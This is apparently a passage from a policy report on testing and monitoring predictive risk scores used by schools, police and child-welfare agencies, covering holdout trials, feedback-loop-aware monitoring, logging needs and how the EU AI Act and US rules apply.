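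One reply to this objection is that nobody knows whether a score helps until someone has tested it. In the radiotherapy example, the patients whose doctors did not use the model would have fared better. The objection is weaker still when the intervention is unwelcome, such as repeated police visits, because people in the comparison group may be glad to go without it.

A trial can also withhold the score without withholding help. In Colorado, teams that could not see the score had the same records as before and could investigate any family the law allowed. Families in that group received the county's existing service.

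Where help is scarce, some people will miss out with or without an experiment. If 300 pupils qualify for 100 tutoring places, 200 will get no tutor. A district could give places to the pupils with the highest scores and hold a lottery among those near the cut-off, whose scores barely differ. The lottery would barely weaken the targeting and would show whether tutoring works for those pupils. With a staggered introduction, every office eventually gets the score, though pupils who leave school before their office's turn never benefit.

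These replies no longer hold once there is good evidence that a score helps, and a trial should stop then. They can't justify randomizing whether an agency investigates an allegation when the law requires an investigation. They don't solve the problem of consent either, since families reported to a child-welfare agency don't choose to take part in a study. But families also don't choose to take part when a county introduces an untested score for everyone, and then there is no comparison group to show whether the score is harming them.

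## How to monitor a score in use, and what the rules require

A score that passes a trial can still fail later because the population changes or staff start using it differently, so agencies need to keep checking it. The usual method is to compare predictions with recorded outcomes and raise an alarm when they diverge. But if staff act on the score, this method can raise an alarm because their help is working, and it can miss harm to people.

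Suppose a district scores 1,000 pupils at a 40% risk of dropping out, and its monitor raises an alarm if fewer than 35% of them drop out.

| What is happening | Risk without intervention | Recorded dropout rate | Ordinary monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring halves the risk | 40% | 20% | Alarm |
| The pupils' risk has fallen, but schools move them to separate classrooms, which doubles it | 20% | 40% | No alarm |
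| The pupils' risk has risen, and tutoring cuts it by a third | 60% | 40% | No alarm |

The only case that triggers an alarm is the one where the score is right and the help works. With the separate classrooms, the score is twice as high as it should be, but predictions and outcomes match perfectly because the intervention causes 200 extra dropouts.

### Adjusting the monitor for what staff do

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of avoiding these errors. Its example is a score for a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, which clinicians see before deciding whether to book an early follow-up appointment. The paper starts from two common measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people predicted to have the outcome who do have it, and negative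 predictive value (NPV) is the share of people predicted not to have it who don't. If clinicians help the patients with high scores, the recorded PPV will be too low and the recorded NPV too high.

The weighting used to estimate untreated risk can correct this. Suppose staff tutor 600 of the 1,000 flagged pupils, and 120 of them drop out, as do 160 of the 400 without a tutor. The recorded PPV is 28%, which sets off the alarm. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, each untutored pupil represents 2.5 flagged pupils, so the PPV without tutoring is 40% and the alarm is false.

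A monitor also has to cope with repeated testing. A team that tested a sound score every month at the usual 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Feng and colleagues use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a method from statistical quality control. For the flagged pupils, it works like this:

C(t) = the largest value, over all starting points s, of Σ (c − wᵢYᵢ), summed over flagged pupils from s to t

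- c is the lowest acceptable PPV, here 0.35.
- Yᵢ is 1 if pupil i drops out and 0 otherwise.
- wᵢ is the pupil's weight, here 2.5 without tutoring and 0 with it.

Without weights, each flagged pupil adds 0.07 to the sum on average, so the sum eventually crosses the alarm limit, whereas with weights each pupil lowers it by 0.05. Trying every starting point stops years of good results from hiding a recent decline. The team sets the limit so that a false alarm is unlikely over the whole period. In the study, the chance of a false alarm was 10% over 4,000 patients.

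The researchers consider three things a team could track, and the table shows what each requires when staff choose whom to help. As in validation, exchangeability means that similar cases that staff did and didn't help would have had the same risk if treated the same way, and positivity means that staff help some, but not all, cases of each kind.

| What the team tracks | What it requires | Main weakness |
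|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV, with and without the intervention | Exchangeability, positivity and an initial period to learn how staff choose | Can miss errors confined to one group |
| PPV and NPV for each named group | The same, plus enough early data to set a limit for each group | Can miss errors in groups that nobody named |
| Over-confidence, meaning predicted risks more extreme than the true ones | Exchangeability, a list of groups and a tolerance for error | Harder to interpret, and a small group can set it off |

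If chance decides who gets the intervention, exchangeability holds by design and the team already knows the weights.

The over-confidence check needs no weights because it compares each person's outcome with the risk predicted for the option that person received. The score must therefore predict risk both with and without the intervention, but Wisconsin's and Allegheny County's scores give only one number. An agency with a single score for untreated risk could run the check on untreated cases alone, but it would learn nothing about the kinds of people whom staff always help.

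Feng and colleagues tested the methods on simulated patients in 12 settings. After the 500th patient, they moved the true risks 10 or 20 percentage points towards 50%, either for everyone or for one group. The ordinary monitor was the fastest to signal a change when risk changed for everyone, partly because the recorded PPV had already dropped when clinicians began using the score, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. The over-confidence check was consistently the best of the methods that adjusted for treatment.

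However, the test favoured that check, because it moved true risks towards 50%, which makes old predictions over-confident. The check doesn't detect the opposite error, such as when the predicted risk is 60% and the true risk rises to 90%. The simulated clinicians also acted only on information in the data, which guaranteed exchangeability. A child-welfare hotline can't assume that exchangeability holds.

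None of these methods corrects a label that the score helps to produce. Feng and colleagues mention that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients who had high scores, but their simulations leave this out. A weighted monitor would count those readmissions as correct predictions, so an agency still needs an outcome that someone else records. Fybish and Susnjak list a method, CB-PDD, for detecting whether a model itself caused a change in the data, but it would not show whether people were better off.

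### What an agency needs to log

An agency can weight its cases only if it knows which people it helped. Without a record of the tutoring, the district would know only that 280 of its 1,000 flagged pupils dropped out, which could be explained in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Dropouts among 400 untutored pupils | Dropouts among 600 tutored pupils | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is right and tutoring halves the risk | 160 | 120 | 280 |
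| The score is too high and tutoring does nothing | 112 | 168 | 280 |
| The score is far too high and tutoring quadruples the risk | 40 | 240 | 280 |

The district should continue the tutoring in the first case, replace it in the second and stop it at once in the third. One extra column in its records would help a lot to distinguish the three cases. If staff had tutored the keenest pupils, the column would not be enough, so the district also needs to know why staff chose the pupils they did.

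| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The score, and the data behind it as they stood that day | Checking the prediction staff received, not one recalculated from corrected records |
| The model's version and any default rule | Telling a change in the model from a change in the people |
| Who saw the score, and when | Knowing whether it could have influenced a decision or the recording of the outcome |
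| The action taken and its date, including a decision to do nothing | Separating the risk from the effect of the intervention |
| The reason for overriding the score | Finding out what staff knew that the data leave out |
| How the outcome came to light | Separating reported incidents from those that staff discovered |

Gaps in such logs weakened the studies of Wisconsin's dropout score and of the PredPol boxes that officers stopped receiving.

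### The trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on one group will work for other people when predictions change the data. In the paper's main example, a job centre predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work and offers training to those at highest risk.

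The paper proves upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on the people in its training data. In outline:

Extra error ≤ (a term that shrinks as n grows) + (a term that grows with m/n)

Here n is the number of people in the data, and m is the number whose data change in response to predictions. Adding people doesn't reduce the second term if the same share respond.

Rodemann and colleagues applied this to German employment records, in what they present only as an illustration. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had some change in their records within 14 days. The limit on the extra error was 0.30, of which 0.29 came from those changes. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale, so the limit is loose. The records also lacked the predictions job centres made at the time, so nobody could tell which changes were responses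 to a prediction.

They then simulated a training programme for another 41,585 people, offering places to between 1% and 50% of them and assuming that every trainee found work. The guarantee weakened as the share of people trained increased.

These are worst-case limits, not measured errors. They don't justify training fewer people to keep a job centre's model accurate, because the centre's purpose is to get people into work. But an agency whose programme is growing should expect its ordinary records to become less informative and plan to gather other evidence. Good logs help because the theory assumes that the agency doesn't know how people respond.

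The paper recommends keeping the original model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using later data to estimate how many people respond to predictions. Scotland's developers likewise wanted to keep using their older score alongside the new one. This advice deals only with changes that predictions cause, but an old model can become outdated for other reasons.

### When an agency may leave cases to chance

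A holdout group or a small amount of random variation can provide the missing evidence. A permanent holdout is harder to justify than a first trial, because the agency may already have good evidence that the score helps. It would be fairer to hold out a small group for a limited time when the agency plans to retrain the model or has reason to think risks have changed.

Which decisions can be randomized depends on the intervention. A lottery for tutoring places among pupils near the cut-off is easy to defend, but it doesn't measure untreated risk among the pupils with the highest scores. A lottery may be used to spare someone a police visit but shouldn't be used to add one, because being drawn in a lottery is not a reason for police to go to a person's home. A child-welfare investigation can both protect a child and intrude on a family, so it is safer to randomize only whether staff see the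 score, as the Colorado trial did.

An agency should also show that it can't learn the same thing without randomizing. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, randomizing follow-up appointments sped up detection when risks changed for patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when risks changed for patients who didn't. It made little difference to the over-confidence check. An agency that randomizes can favour the recommended option, as those simulations did, and let staff override the random assignment in an emergency if they log the reason.

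The law on holdout groups is less settled than the ethics. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers test high-risk systems on real cases before release. Participants must normally give informed consent, except in some police tests. A test can last six months and can be extended once for six more, which is too short to find out whether a 13-year-old finishes high school. The Act does not specifically address holdout groups for a system already in use, so their legality depends on other law, such as national rules on equal treatment and the duties of each agency.

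### When the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions of individual crime | 2 February 2025 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some in education, policing and public services | 2 December 2027 |
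| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

It is unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data counts as a significant change of design. If it doesn't, a school district could retrain an existing score every year, and these duties would not apply until 2030.

An agency can't always avoid the duties by saying that a score only advises staff. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but a system listed in Annex III always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, according to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. The annex does not mention child-protection screening by name, so a score like Allegheny County's might fall outside it.

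### Does the feedback-loop duty cover retraining?

Under Article 15(4) of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also deal with any feedback loops that remain.

This rule does not bind American agencies, but their systems help show its limits. PredPol's software re-estimated its formula every morning, so it continued to learn in any ordinary sense. Wisconsin's department trained new models once a year and kept them fixed between updates. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting" how it works. That favours a narrow reading, under which yearly retraining by staff would not count. On a broader reading, Wisconsin's system also learned from the effects of its own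 predictions, but more slowly. Courts are unlikely to settle the question before the duty applies in December 2027.

A model can also be part of a feedback loop if it stays fixed while in use. Allegheny County's tool counts earlier referrals and cases, so one high score can lead to records that raise the next score. The output then influences a later input, but Article 15(4) does not cover fixed models.

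Article 10 closes part of the gap by requiring developers to examine the data used to train and test a high-risk model for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. That duty should cover yearly retraining. The European Union's new Article 4a uses similar wording. It lets agencies that use a score process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias. Both articles concern bias, and neither clearly covers a retrained model that understates everyone's risk because past help worked.

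### Monitoring under the Act

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still complies with the Act. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but not proof that anyone benefits. A developer could therefore try to meet the duty with an ordinary monitor, even one that records a prediction as wrong when help prevented the predicted outcome. In 2026 the European Union dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template and told the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to ask developers to account for interventions.

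Police forces may provide less data than other agencies, because the Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes their "sensitive operational data" from this monitoring. If that includes patrol records, developers will lack the information they need to tell whether patrols are affecting the forecast.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and agencies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Allegheny County's label takes two years to observe and Wisconsin's takes at least four, so an agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period would delete them before it knew the outcomes. The rules don't clearly require a record of what staff did for each person.

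Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The others were still in development.

### The ban on predicting individual crime

Article 5 bans systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban tools that help staff assess a person's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

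The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". Chicago's score used arrests and shootings, and it is unclear whether a criminal record counts as part of a profile or as a separate factual basis. In Pasco County, analysts chose targets by hand from a list that an algorithm had produced, so a police force with a similar programme could argue that it did not rely solely on profiling. Forecasts about places fall outside the ban unless they also assess individuals. They are probably not high-risk either, because the policing uses in Annex III mostly concern individuals.

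The ban does not depend on evidence of accuracy or effect. A prohibited score stays prohibited even if it is accurate and reduces crime.

### US federal guidance and California's inventory

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them for poor performance and harm. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless they have a waiver.

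The memorandum comes closer than the EU's Act to requiring evidence of a system's effect. Tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and agencies must support the benefit they expect with measurements or qualitative analysis. But this benefit is expected rather than measured, and the memorandum doesn't require a comparison with people whose cases staff handled without the system. It also doesn't bind states, counties or local police, which ran all the American systems examined here.

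California requires its technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Johnson (2026) reported in *California admits using high-risk AI* that officials found six such systems a year after reporting none, and that some of the six should have been included in the earlier report. The 2023 law that created the inventory requires each entry to describe the system's purpose, data and safeguards, along with the results of any research into how well it works compared with the alternatives.

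The law requires agencies to disclose any such research they have, but not to prove a score's accuracy or effect, so an agency with no research can still comply. The law also covers only state bodies, so the inventory would not include a county's child-welfare score or a city's crime forecast.
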